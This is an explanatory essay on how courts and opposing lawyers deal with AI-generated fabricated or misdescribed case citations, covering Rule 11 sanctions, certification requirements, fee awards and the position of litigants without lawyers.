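British tribunals may be more forgiving toward people without lawyers. Chambers' *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* discusses a trade mark appeal in which the tribunal wrote that such a person should not be punished for honestly misunderstanding what a case stands for, but might be for citing a fabricated one. This distinction makes sense for someone who read an opinion and misunderstood it, but it is harder to apply to someone who copied a chatbot's false description of a real case without reading the opinion, and who may have been just as honest.

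### What the opposing side should do

No general rule requires lawyers to check an opponent's citations, but failing to check them can cost their side money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California court fined the lawyer $10,000 for his false quotations but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the errors and seem to have learned of them from the court's own order. Errors that opponents miss can also spread, as happened with the proposed order in the California dog case.

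A lawyer who finds a misdescribed case in an opponent's brief has several ways to raise it. Under federal Rule 11, she can serve a motion for sanctions on her opponent, but she then has to wait 21 days before filing it, so that he can withdraw or correct the brief. This is a problem if the court might rule before the 21 days are up. She can also point out the errors in her next brief or in a letter, as the defendants did in *Leiske*, and leave it to the judge to demand an explanation.

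Under Rule 11, a court can award the opposing side its legal fees only if that side filed a motion for sanctions, though judges can sometimes award fees under other powers. A judge who raises the issue without a motion may also have to meet a higher standard. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, the judge generally has to find that the lawyer who cited the case acted in bad faith, because the lawyer did not get the 21 days to fix the problem that a motion would have allowed.

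The warning also has to be easy to find. Overstock raised Lexos's errors in a footnote and an attachment to a brief about an expert witness. The judge later said that nothing in the docket text, the public description of each filing, indicated an allegation of sanctionable conduct. A short, separate letter with a clear title would have been harder to miss.

A lawyer who accuses an opponent of misciting cases should be as accurate as they expect the opponent's brief to be. A good table of disputed citations quotes each sentence from the brief next to the relevant passage from the opinion, and separates false quotations and misstated outcomes from readings that are merely generous. Arguable readings belong in the argument on the merits, because a judge who sees one listed with an invented quotation may reasonably doubt the rest of the list.

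Lawyers who uncover false citations can recover the cost of that work. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But few clients can count on such an award, and many opponents have no lawyer.

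### Rules that require a statement about checking

Some courts want lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-written text. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-written text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead of adopting the requirement. Two years later, Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was getting worse.

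That does not show that the rejected rule would have worked, since a lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases may sign a certificate just as carelessly. But a certificate could still help in one respect, because a lawyer may not know that a citation is false, but she does know whether anyone has read the case. If she certifies that someone did when nobody has, she has made a knowingly false statement, and the court no longer has to work out what she believed about the law.

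A certification has to cover more than the existence of the case. Florida's requirement that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" leaves unclear whether they must also support the claims made for them. In *Dorsey v. Jones* (2025), a magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery required anyone using generative AI in that case to name the tool, identify the passages it had created, and confirm that a person had reviewed them. The review had to confirm that each authority "stands for the cited provision", which a lawyer who had read only the case name and page number could not truthfully certify.

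In the 2025 Delaware case *An v. Archblock*, a man representing himself insisted that his authorities were directly relevant and on point. Vice Chancellor Will found that this was untrue and denied his motion, according to the Delaware Courts opinion. She did not fine him, but required him to include a certification about AI in any later filing.

### Heavier sanctions or easier checking

One argument for heavier sanctions is that current ones are small. Suppose a brief contains an unsupported citation, reading all its authorities would take ten hours, and the lawyer values each hour at $300. If courts notice and punish such errors one time in 20, a $2,500 fine costs her $125 on average, while reading the cases would cost $3,000. The fine would have to be $60,000 for the average penalty to match the cost of reading. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the damage to her reputation,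 which can be much worse than a fine, as the North Carolina lawyer's case shows. But they suggest that a fine of a few thousand dollars is a weak deterrent for a lawyer who expects nobody to check her citations.

By the same arithmetic, better detection would reduce the fine needed. If courts caught half of these errors, a fine of $6,000 would be enough. If a checking tool reduced the reading to five hours, $3,000 would be enough. Catching more errors also has an advantage over raising the fine, because more of them are corrected before a judge relies on them.

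Severe sanctions can also hurt clients for their lawyers' misconduct. NYSBA describes a federal judge in New York who entered a default judgment, which ended the case against one side without a trial, because that side's lawyer had repeated his errors and hidden them. This appears to be the case that led to the $39,000 award. Rule 11 gives clients some protection by barring fines against a represented client for a lawyer's baseless legal contentions. A default judgment does not have that limit, and a client with a good case may have to sue the lawyer to recover what the judgment cost.

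Misdescribed cases are harder to prove than fabricated ones because lawyers can argue at length about how broadly a court ruled. Between 1983 and 1993, federal judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a Rule 11 violation, and lawyers accused each other so often that sanctions became a major source of litigation. The 1993 amendment made sanctions optional and added the 21-day period for withdrawing or correcting a challenged filing. Large automatic penalties for unsupported citations could bring those disputes back and make lawyers afraid to argue in good faith for extending a precedent.

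But most of the lawyers in these cases could have opened the opinions in minutes, so better access would not have solved their problem. In one case from the law firm Ropes & Gray's list of court rulings on AI, a lawyer did all his research with Lexis's AI product, Protégé, and did not check the results. Judge Mehta called this "reckless" and "singularly egregious". He ordered the lawyer's side to pay some of the defendant's legal fees and to send the court's opinion to the Pennsylvania bar.

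Courts can design a sanction to teach other lawyers as well as to punish. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered a New York lawyer to pay an organization for lawyers in her field, intellectual property, but did not fine her local colleague. It told both lawyers to send the ruling and their updated AI policies to local legal organizations and ask them to share the documents with their members. Nobody seems to have studied whether this prevents more errors than a larger fine would.

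The argument for access is much stronger for people without lawyers. Many of them lack the subscriptions that lawyers use and may not know that a chatbot can misdescribe a real case. A heavy fine could drive someone with a valid claim and no other help out of court. A free tool that opened the cited page next to the sentence would help that person far more, as well as the judge and the opponent who have to check the filing.

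The most sensible policy is to make a lawyer's sanctions depend on what the lawyer did after learning of the error. A lawyer who promptly discloses a misdescribed case, corrects the description wherever it appears and pays for the opponent's wasted time has repaired most of the harm. Courts have better reason to be severe with a lawyer who hides how the error arose or keeps defending the description after reading the opinion.
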